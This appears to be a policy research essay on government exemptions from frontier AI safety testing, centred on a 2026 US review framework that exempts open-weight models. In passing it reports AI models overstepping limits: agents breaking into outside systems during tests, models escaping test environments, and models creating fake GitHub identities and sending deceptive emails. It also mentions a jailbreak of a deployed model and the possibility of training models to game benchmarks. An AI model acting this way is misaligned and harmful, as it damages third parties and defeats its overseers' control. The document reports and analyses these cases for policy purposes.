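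Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. DeepSeek could therefore train a model far better at hacking than anything on the market and use it internally without an assessment under these measures. The exemption suits a law mainly about what the public reads, but it would be a serious gap in a law about dangerous capabilities, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations during testing. The exemption applies regardless of nationality, but the duties fall almost entirely on Chinese companies because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

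In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the plan in vaguer terms. In 2025 ministers postponed the bill, saying they wanted a broader one that would also cover copyright. Britain's AI Security Institute meanwhile tests models, including American ones, by agreement with their developers. The delay postpones the planned rules equally for OpenAI and for Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company.

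Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems. In 2023 the government proposed adding duties for general-purpose models. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. A voluntary code from September 2023 remained, under which companies promise to test their models, including by adversarial testing. Cohere, the main Canadian developer of large models, signed it. In December 2024, the government promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing capacity. The bill's failure freed every developer from the proposed duties, and Cohere has no exemption of its own.

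### The five countries by route

Of the five countries, only South Korea and China have binding duties from which a developer could be exempt. Japan chose not to create any, while Britain and Canada planned some but did not enact them. South Korea's rule is the only one likely to affect domestic and foreign developers differently, though the difference is not yet visible because the grace period covers both.

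| Country | Route | Are domestic developers spared? | Are foreign developers spared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Threshold above the domestic models; non-enforcement until at least January 2027 | Yes, by both | Probably not the largest by the threshold; yes by non-enforcement |
| China | Exception in the text for systems not offered to the public | Only for those systems | On the same terms, though few offer services there |
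| Britain | Postponement of the bill itself | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Failure of the bill | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | No testing duty in the law | Yes | Yes |

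## Washington reviews closed models and exempts open ones, 2026

At the start of 2026, no federal law or order required American developers to test their models or report on them. By late July, the government had reviewed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before their general release. In August, the White House turned these improvised reviews into a voluntary framework, which it explained to selected companies but has not published. The framework covers closed American frontier models and exempts open-weight models, whether an American or a Chinese company built them.

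### The June order

The change began in April, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities and restricted access to it. Within weeks the White House was considering a formal federal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without having the power to block them.

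On May 5 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST described CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. It lost that role on June 2, when President Trump signed an order that put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of the new reviews and required them only to consult the Commerce Department.

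Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30 days, though some industry officials wanted 14.

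The White House order lets the developer of a "covered frontier model" work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will get the model after the government does. A company that wanted to give its partners the model on October 1 would give it to the government by September 1. The order does not specify how long partners would have the model before its public release. If they had it for two weeks, the public would get it on October 15, about six weeks after the government.

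### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market. It directed the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an August 3 letter from five Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026). Mythos 5 was for selected partners, while Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to anyone.

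The department used export controls, which can apply inside the United States because sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there may count as exporting it. The directive therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. On June 26 the department let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and the models returned the next day.

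The security concern was that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that could get Fable 5 to describe security weaknesses in websites. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* calls the grounds for the ban questionable and cites Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who considers such information far more useful to defenders than to attackers. Moussouris may be right about this jailbreak, but officials could reasonably worry that a safeguard that failed once would fail again on something worse. Their choice to restrict foreigners' access is harder to defend, because it ended up cutting off American hospitals and banks.

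One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks might have prevented the export controls. The government and the industry had no such scale, and 17 months earlier Trump had scrapped the Biden-era requirement to report safety test results, including jailbreaks.

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The general release followed on July 9. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive".

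The Center for American Progress sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other frontier developer. Such a threat would plausibly explain OpenAI's behaviour, since the company had just seen a competitor lose its best product worldwide for 18 days, with no public standard for getting it back. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, though nobody has reported that officials pressed it to.

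### Who has to submit a model

The White House explained the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia at a closed meeting on August 4, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which the framework would bind, had reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026).

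People briefed on the framework told Axios that a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Ramkumar's sources said the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined, and one source summarised the definition for Axios in September as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean".

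During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it. Models can be dangerous before release, and one of the models in OpenAI's hacking incident was unreleased. But this rule probably takes effect too late to prevent much of that danger, because officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. By then, a company's engineers may have been using the model for months.

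| Model | Does the framework cover it? | What would change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American model with state-of-the-art hacking ability, such as the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | Yes | Publishing the weights |
| Closed American model behind the frontier | Probably not | Greater hacking ability |
| American open-weight model at the frontier | No | Keeping the weights closed |
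| Chinese open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 | No | Nothing, since the framework leaves out closed Chinese models too |

The second row may include large companies. Ramkumar reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Meta "might not have to" submit their models. No exemption names either company. Their models may not be good enough at hacking to meet the definition, which is so vague that the companies and the White House could disagree about whether they do. xAI's models might still undergo tests under its separate agreement with CAISI.

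Meta's case shows the limits of a rule that covers only frontier models. On August 5, the day after the meeting, Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The outside testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Irregular did not consider this an escape. The model still found a vulnerability in a real service and made unauthorised changes. Meta had put the model on sale weeks before disclosing the incident.

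The framework is an odd way to favour American industry because it asks the three American companies with the strongest models to wait for a review, while Moonshot, a Chinese start-up whose Kimi models compete with theirs, can publish at any time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than they feared Chinese competitors.

The exemption may favour American companies that depend on open models, most obviously Nvidia, which develops open-weight models and sells chips to businesses that run those made by others. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the August meeting, and Nvidia staff attended the meeting, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). This shows that Nvidia had access to officials, but not that Huang asked for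 the exemption or that officials granted it because of him.

### Should open models be exempt?

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, explained the exemption by saying that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He told a security conference in Las Vegas that such AI had a "tremendous role", The Straits Times reported.

Much of the industry agreed. On July 24, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They wrote that open models let a start-up or a university build on advanced AI without training its own, keep its data private and switch suppliers. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers can find flaws that a single company misses.

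These are good arguments against banning open models, but they don't apply to testing them, and the signatories didn't claim they did. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and wrote favourably of benchmarking, evaluation and red-teaming. They also conceded that a developer loses control of a model's weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

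Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American ones. Nvidia and a new lobby, the Little Tech Association, campaigned to prevent this. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" by also helping to free open models from risk review.

#### Chinese developers are out of reach

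Moonshot has little reason to send an unreleased model to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models). He considers the use of Chinese models a separate fight over market access and government purchasing.

He is right about review before release, but his point explains only why the framework leaves out Moonshot, not why it leaves out Nvidia, which is based in California. Evaluators can still test open models after release because anyone can download the weights. CAISI tested Kimi K3 that way in July.

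The government has other ways to act against a dangerous Chinese model. In 2025 it considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also weighed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would cut them off from American business unless a licence was granted. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. American cloud companies are one likely chokepoint, because few users own enough hardware to run a model with a trillion parameters.

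#### How far behind are open models?

In August 2026, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett wrote in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models did not yet match the top American ones. That was still true in December, but the gap was small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from Artificial Analysis benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind by the same estimate.

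The framework is about hacking, where the gap between open and closed models is wider. In October, Epoch AI estimated that gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, so if open models followed at that distance, one of them would have matched its hacking ability by October or November. It may take longer, because Epoch had also judged Mythos to be about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. Even then, the ability that alarmed the White House would be free to download at some point in 2027.

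A lag of this size gives defenders some time. When an open model gains a dangerous skill, closed models have usually had it for months, and software companies have been able to use them to fix the flaws that such models find. This is the strongest argument for treating open models more lightly, but it depends on the flaws being fixed, and small hospitals and local utilities are often slow to install the fixes.

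The lag still can't justify the exemption as written. An open model well behind the frontier isn't state-of-the-art, so the framework wouldn't cover it even without the exemption. The exemption matters only for an open model that has caught up, and the argument from lower capability doesn't apply to such a model. Officials seem to have seen the problem. Mitchell reported that they told companies at the August 4 meeting that they might add open models later, and by the end of that month they were reportedly preparing to add those that reached the frontier.

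Review also shortens the closed developers' lead. If a company would otherwise have released its model at once, a full 30-day review takes up about a third of a three-month lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies can reduce the delay by running their own final tests during the review, but Anthropic and OpenAI still lose time that their Chinese competitors don't.

#### Testing before the weights are out

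A developer can hardly recall an open model after release, whereas Anthropic could switch off its closed models in June. The week before release therefore matters much more for an open model.

MacCarthy's example is Meta, which plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the model that broke into an outside company. He finds it senseless that this business decision should exempt the new model from the testing a closed one would get. He adds that open models can misbehave in much the same way, citing researchers' report that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

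A common reply is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless, because users can remove them, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs. This answer is not very convincing, because a closed model's developer can refuse to offer fine-tuning and can block customers who seem to be copying its model, whereas an open-weight developer can't stop anyone from doing either.

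A stronger answer is that the review needn't depend on safeguards. CAISI often tests closed models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and it could test open ones the same way to learn what a hostile user could do with them. If it found that a forthcoming open model could break into software that many water utilities use, 30 days' notice would let the utilities install a fix before the weights came out, rather than start work on the same day as the attackers. The June order provides early access for just this purpose, so the exemption leaves out the models for which a head start would help most.

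Deciding what to do when an open model fails its assessment is harder. MacCarthy wants such models banned. He admits that copies would survive, but expects a ban to apply to the hosting platform Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, which would keep the model away from ordinary businesses. A ban would do little against a foreign intelligence service with its own servers. It would work best before publication, when there are no copies yet, and that again requires a test before release.

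Some open-weight developers don't welcome the exemption. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models if those models seemed "government-approved". Others expect the exemption to help them catch up with the leaders, since they will face fewer obstacles. Both may be right about different customers, since a bank will probably care more about a federal review than a start-up will.

### A rulebook that only some companies have seen

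The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the framework on time but did not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). At the meeting the next day, officials did not let participants scan or photograph it, so several companies are following it largely from memory.

The five senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, had written to the administration the day before the meeting. They accepted that officials might have had real security concerns about Anthropic's models, but objected that nobody could predict the next intervention. They argued that if a hospital might lose an American model overnight under rules it can't read, it has a reason to choose a Chinese one.

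As evidence, the senators mentioned that one Chinese AI company's shares had roughly doubled after the June 12 directive. They also wrote that the company that OpenAI's models hacked had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused to help. The share price is weak evidence because many things could have moved it. The second example is stronger, although it concerns the models' refusals more than the government's procedures. The senators asked for answers within 30 days on nine matters, including the criteria for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so and a company's right to appeal.

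Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they didn't know enough about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the White House largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. But Forlini's sources saw "a variety of smaller companies" at the meeting, and a White House official told Politico that the administration was working with "many more" partners than the three leading laboratories. Both accounts can be true, since a few small companies may have attended while most did not.

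Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a Washington non-profit, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the coalition, which ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. The organisations warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies capture regulators and entrench their own models. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public.

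Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing. The security reason is sound for the hacking benchmark. If developers knew its questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and hackers could learn which weaknesses the government worries about most. The same reason is much less convincing for the definition of a covered model or the steps of a review. As Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Mitchell, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works."

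The government could publish each version of the rules with a date, so frequent changes are hardly a reason to hide them. Cairncross argued more broadly for informality, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours" after completing its process. He has a point about fixed technical criteria, as the ageing compute thresholds in Europe and South Korea show, but a framework can be both flexible and public.

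Secrecy is the main obstacle to establishing whether the government favours some companies. If officials reviewed one company's model for 30 days and cleared a rival's after five, outsiders would have no rule to compare the decisions with. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of covered models among the unknowns. The Information reported in November that the administration was still withholding information about the framework.

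### British testing and incident reports

The administration also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

While the request stood, it spared American developers a foreign test that some had been willing to take. British testing is voluntary, so the request did not relieve them of a legal duty, but it did remove a useful second opinion. In July the British institute found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails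 to the people who maintain real programs.

The institute bears some responsibility, because it had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. But the result was about how models behave when nobody has told them to attack a real target, which a benchmark of hacking ability may not measure. A government could have legitimate reasons to keep an unreleased model in the country, such as the risk of theft, but that risk is hard to cite as a reason to withhold a model from Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners.

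The August framework also included no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Axios pointed out in September that Congress had passed no law on such reports either, and that the state laws did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The EU already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

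On October 9, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. At least in wording, this restored the kind of obligation that Trump had abolished on his first day in office. Because no act of Congress backs the demand, compliance probably depends, as with the prerelease reviews, on companies wanting to stay on good terms with an administration that can take their products off the market. Reports to the task force would not necessarily reach the public or the model's customers.

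### Proposals for the next Congress

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models before August, so the exemption was a setback for him. Anthropic sells only closed models and would gain if reviews delayed its open competitors too. That interest doesn't make him wrong, and his plan would also make Anthropic's own voluntary reviews mandatory.

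In November Amodei set out a fuller plan in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge has some merit, since large companies can absorb such costs most easily, but a law limited to frontier developers would not apply to most small companies.

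Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, funded by American brokers, that writes and enforces rules for them under government supervision. Companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. The regulator could hire engineers at industry salaries and revise its tests quickly. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies that edited the August framework, dominated it, smaller developers would object to their influence.

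Members of Congress introduced two relevant bills in 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties and would put oversight of frontier models into a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its Democratic sponsors, argues that this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" rather than in the national security apparatus, where the NSA's director now decides which models the government reviews.

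The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided the government discloses the decision and the developer can challenge it in court. These protections would also cover open-weight models. Under such a law, Anthropic could have asked a judge in June whether one narrow jailbreak justified a worldwide shutdown. MacCarthy would go further and require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to undergo a safety review before entering the American market. This is the only one of these proposals that would clearly end Moonshot's advantage over Anthropic, at least among customers who obey the law.

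Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that the present Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A new law would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

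## Do competitiveness and national character justify an exemption?

Supporters of exemptions mostly give two reasons. One is competitiveness, since testing takes time and money and foreign rivals may not have to do it. The other is the company's national character. They argue that a government can trust a domestic developer more than a foreign one, or needs it too much to hold it back.

### What testing and reporting cost

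*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic outside audit of a frontier developer's safety practices costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. Continuous access for auditors could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends the basic audit as a minimum for all frontier developers and the deeper one as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

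Developers' budgets vary enormously. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, disclosed what they spent on it when they went public. The last column of the table uses $5 million as an example of "several million".

| Developer | Research computing in about a year | A $1 million audit | $5 million of continuous auditing |
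|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 0.7% | 3.5% |

Either audit would be a negligible expense for OpenAI. MiniMax would pay the same amount from a budget 35 times smaller, and continuous auditing would cost it about as much as 13 days of its research computing. The burden is heavier for a company that is behind, but not heavy enough to determine whether it can compete.

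The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which would have applied to every foundation model. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, as well as outside evaluations, documentation and a quality management system. The total comes to about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The larger model takes a hundred times as much computation, but its compliance costs are less than twice as high, so they fall from 1.34% to 0.07% of the total investment.

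The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and its percentages are probably too low. It counts the full price of the chips as an investment in one model, although a developer can reuse them for the next one. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of a 10^26 training run in 2023 at roughly $100 million. The compliance cost is about 1.5% of that, which is some 20 times The Future Society's figure but still small.

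An audit's share of training costs should fall further as training gets more expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most computationally demanding models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Growth has since slowed somewhat. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, which means the cost has about doubled every year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, so a $1 million audit would have added 0.2%.

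Reporting takes less work than testing, although the industry disputes the official figures. The Commerce Department estimated that the reporting rule under Biden's order would take each company about 333 hours a year. CCIA (2024), a lobby for technology companies, called quarterly reports too burdensome and asked for one or two a year, with 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) checked the official estimate for the federal rule by asking three chatbots to play a compliance officer at a covered company. Claude's estimate for the first year was 1,140 hours, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280. Rinehart concludes from this and two similar tests on Californian privacy rules that officials underestimate the costs. For the federal rule, only Claude's estimate gives that conclusion much support, and none of the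 three estimates is based on experience of compliance work. Even 1,140 hours would cost only about $169,000 at $148 an hour, the rate Rinehart gives for a cybersecurity consultant.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the usual reply to complaints about cost, which is that the covered developers are few and rich enough to pay. Mistral is rich enough today, since the €3 billion it raised in September 2026 would pay for more than 3,000 audits at $1 million each.

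Cost is a good reason to exempt small developers, but a size threshold does that without regard to nationality. Two start-ups with the same budget, one in Lyon and one in Shanghai, would find an audit equally hard to afford.

Mistral AI's proposals for simplifying EU digital law mostly target duplication. In its playbook for European AI, Mistral says that overlapping laws make companies report the same things several times, which burdens small ones most. It wants a single EU platform for incident reports with common deadlines, such as 72 hours, and it wants standards to be ready before the rules that depend on them apply. The exemption it proposes there covers requirements that repeat ones a company already meets. An authority could adopt all of these proposals and still test every frontier model.

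### What a 30-day wait costs

The wait for a review may cost a developer more than the review itself. Canada's Cohere had $240 million in annual recurring revenue last year, according to Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*. If a new model would raise that by a fifth, releasing it a month late would cost the company about $4 million in sales. *Automated Compliance* expects AI agents to make much compliance work cheap, from running evaluations to filing reports, but they can't shorten a 30-day waiting period.

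A developer also loses ground to its rivals. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Thirty days of progress is therefore worth

14 × 30 / 365 ≈ 1.15 points.

This is much less than the gap between Mistral and the leaders last spring. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on April 23, 2026, a score of 161.7. Mistral Medium 3.5 came out five days later and scored 142.5, which is 19.2 points lower. A 30-day review would have widened that gap by 6%. OpenAI's o1 had reached Mistral's score in December 2024, so Mistral was about 16 months behind, and a review would have made it 17. A month of progress is also smaller than the uncertainty in a single score, since Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9.

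The wait matters much more between companies that are nearly level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored 161.1 and 161.6. If the government had reviewed only one of them, the wait could have changed which company had the better model on sale. This is a reason to give close rivals the same wait, but it doesn't support exempting a company that is far behind.

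The delays don't add up either, provided that a developer can train its next model while officials test the current one. The tenth model would then come out 30 days late, just like the first. The delay would grow only if the developer also had to stop using the model being tested in its own research, as Dario Amodei has proposed for much stronger models.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, thinks the company is closer to the leaders than such scores suggest. He told CNBC in September that the American lead is "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation would close the gap "very significantly" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). If he is right, a month's wait would hurt Mistral more than the April figures suggest. But its models would also be nearly as capable as the ones that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make it harder to argue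 that they need no testing.

### Investment after Europe's privacy law

Much of the evidence that European rules drive away investors comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in European technology companies with deals in American ones, before and after that date. This comparison helps to separate the law's effect from worldwide changes in investment. For example, if European deals fell by 5% while American ones rose by 10%, the estimated effect of the law would be a drop of roughly 15 percentage points.

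Their 2018 working paper found that European companies received about 18% fewer deals relative to American ones, and that the average deal was about 40% smaller. Their follow-up study found that foreign investors pulled back more than European ones.

Those are large effects, but they come from the first months after the GDPR took effect. Some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it. Others may have moved their money to American companies, and the comparison would count that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain. The GDPR also applied to American companies with European customers, so if it hurt them too, the comparison understates the damage.

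Another GDPR study, a working paper cited in *Automated Compliance*, estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave Google's Play Store and reduced the benefit consumers got from the app market by about a third. Many of the apps that left probably came from very small developers, for whom even a few days with a lawyer can cost more than an app earns.

The analogy's main weakness is that the GDPR applies to nearly every company that handles personal data, including two-person start-ups, while Europe's safety-testing duties apply to only a handful of AI developers. The studies are therefore decent evidence against a rule like Parliament's 2023 draft, or against broad duties for companies that use AI in hiring and health care. They provide little evidence about investors in a company that can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

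Mistral is a more direct example, though it is a single case. It raised its €3 billion a month after the EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The AI Act evidently didn't deter these investors, though they might have offered more without it.

### If the rival government exempts its own developers

Some foreign rivals do have safety duties. China requires a security assessment for its main public chatbots, and the EU's duties apply to anyone who offers a model there. Where rivals have no such duties, each government has a reason to exempt its own developers, and a simple game shows the result.

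Suppose two countries each have a leading developer, and each government can either enforce safety duties against its own developer or exempt it. An exemption shifts 3 units of benefit, such as sales and investment, from the rival country to the exempting one. It also does 2 units of harm to each country, because an untested model can cause damage in both. A government that exempts alone therefore gets 3 − 2 = 1, while its rival gets −3 − 2 = −5. If both exempt, the gains cancel out and each country gets −4 from the harm of two untested models.

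| | The rival enforces | The rival exempts |
|---|---|---|
| **We enforce** | We get 0, the rival 0 | We get −5, the rival +1 |
| **We exempt** | We get +1, the rival −5 | We get −4, the rival −4 |

Each government does better by exempting its developers, whatever the other does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival enforces, and −4 instead of −5 if the rival exempts. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both governments exempt and get −4, although both would have got 0 if they had enforced.

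A government in this game gains by exempting its developers whenever its own benefit exceeds the harm at home. It has no reason to count the harm to its rival. If the harm in each country is 4 instead of 2, exempting alone yields 3 − 4 = −1, so neither government does it. Neither does it if the total harm stays at 4 but 3.5 falls at home and 0.5 abroad, because exempting alone then yields 3 − 3.5 = −0.5.

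The units are invented, so the game can't show whether real governments face this dilemma. The cost estimates suggest that an exemption saves a frontier developer little, at most a few percent of its research budget and perhaps a month's delay. Who is harmed depends on what goes wrong. A biased hiring program mainly hurts applicants in the countries where employers use it. A model that helps criminals break into hospitals can do damage anywhere, so the country that exempted its developer suffers only part of the harm.

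Governments also act on the harm they expect. A minister who thinks AI developers exaggerate the dangers sees a gain of 3 and no harm, and will exempt the developers even if the true harm is 10.

Testing rules that cover every model sold in a country, wherever its developer is based, can change the result. If both governments adopt such rules, a developer exempted at home still has to pass the other country's test to sell there. Suppose this halves the benefit of an exemption from 3 to 1.5. The benefit is then smaller than the harm of 2 at home, so neither government exempts its developers. Exempting domestic firms from a rule that already covers their foreign competitors gives the domestic firms an advantage rather than equal terms.

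Governments also deal with each other repeatedly. If one exempts its developers and the other responds by exempting its own in every later round, the first gains 1 once and then loses 4 in each later round. Enforcing is then better if a government values each round at more than a fifth of the one before. But retaliation requires the other government to notice the exemption. A foreign government can read an exemption written into a statute, but it may not find out that a regulator is quietly not enforcing the rules against a company.

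### Is a domestic company more accountable?

A domestic developer is easier to hold to account because a government can enforce orders and fines most easily against companies with offices in its own country. But the government can only penalize the developer for breaking duties it has, so a government that exempts the developer gives up this advantage.

The argument from national values suits other parts of AI policy better. A ministry may reasonably prefer a model that knows the country's laws, languages and history for use in schools or public offices. But that knowledge doesn't affect whether the model can break into a bank's network. Mistral's Large 4, a French model, tried to go beyond its test environment, as American models had done before it.

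Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, reports that Mistral also gets around 40% of its revenue from outside Europe, including the United States. Mensch avoids presenting the company as merely a regional champion.

### Aleph Alpha and Cohere

A company's nationality can also change. Aleph Alpha, one of the two start-ups that France and Germany had in mind when they opposed binding rules in 2023, signed a merger agreement with Cohere on September 16, 2026. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The merger still needed regulatory approval at signing.

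The two companies were hardly equals. Aleph Alpha had stopped trying to build frontier models, and its latest public accounts show revenue of less than €1 million for 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, left earlier in 2026. NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere* says the merger is "in effect" a takeover.

If the EU had exempted developers with headquarters in Europe from safety testing in 2023, the exemption would have covered Aleph Alpha but not Cohere. Once their merger is complete, Cohere could claim it too because of the Berlin headquarters, even for a model that its engineers had designed and trained in Canada, although the merger would not make that model any safer.

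Lawmakers could try to prevent this by defining a domestic company more strictly, for example by where its owners live or its engineers work. But large developers raise money and hire people in many countries, and a company that wanted the exemption could restructure to meet the definition. A threshold based on compute or capability is also imperfect, but at least it depends on the model rather than the company.

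### Does the state already know the company?

A government that buys from a developer or owns part of it might need fewer formal reports. In November 2026, for example, Germany's finance ministry approved a stake in Cohere for a symbolic €1. The stake carries extensive special rights, and the digital ministry is considering a larger stake.

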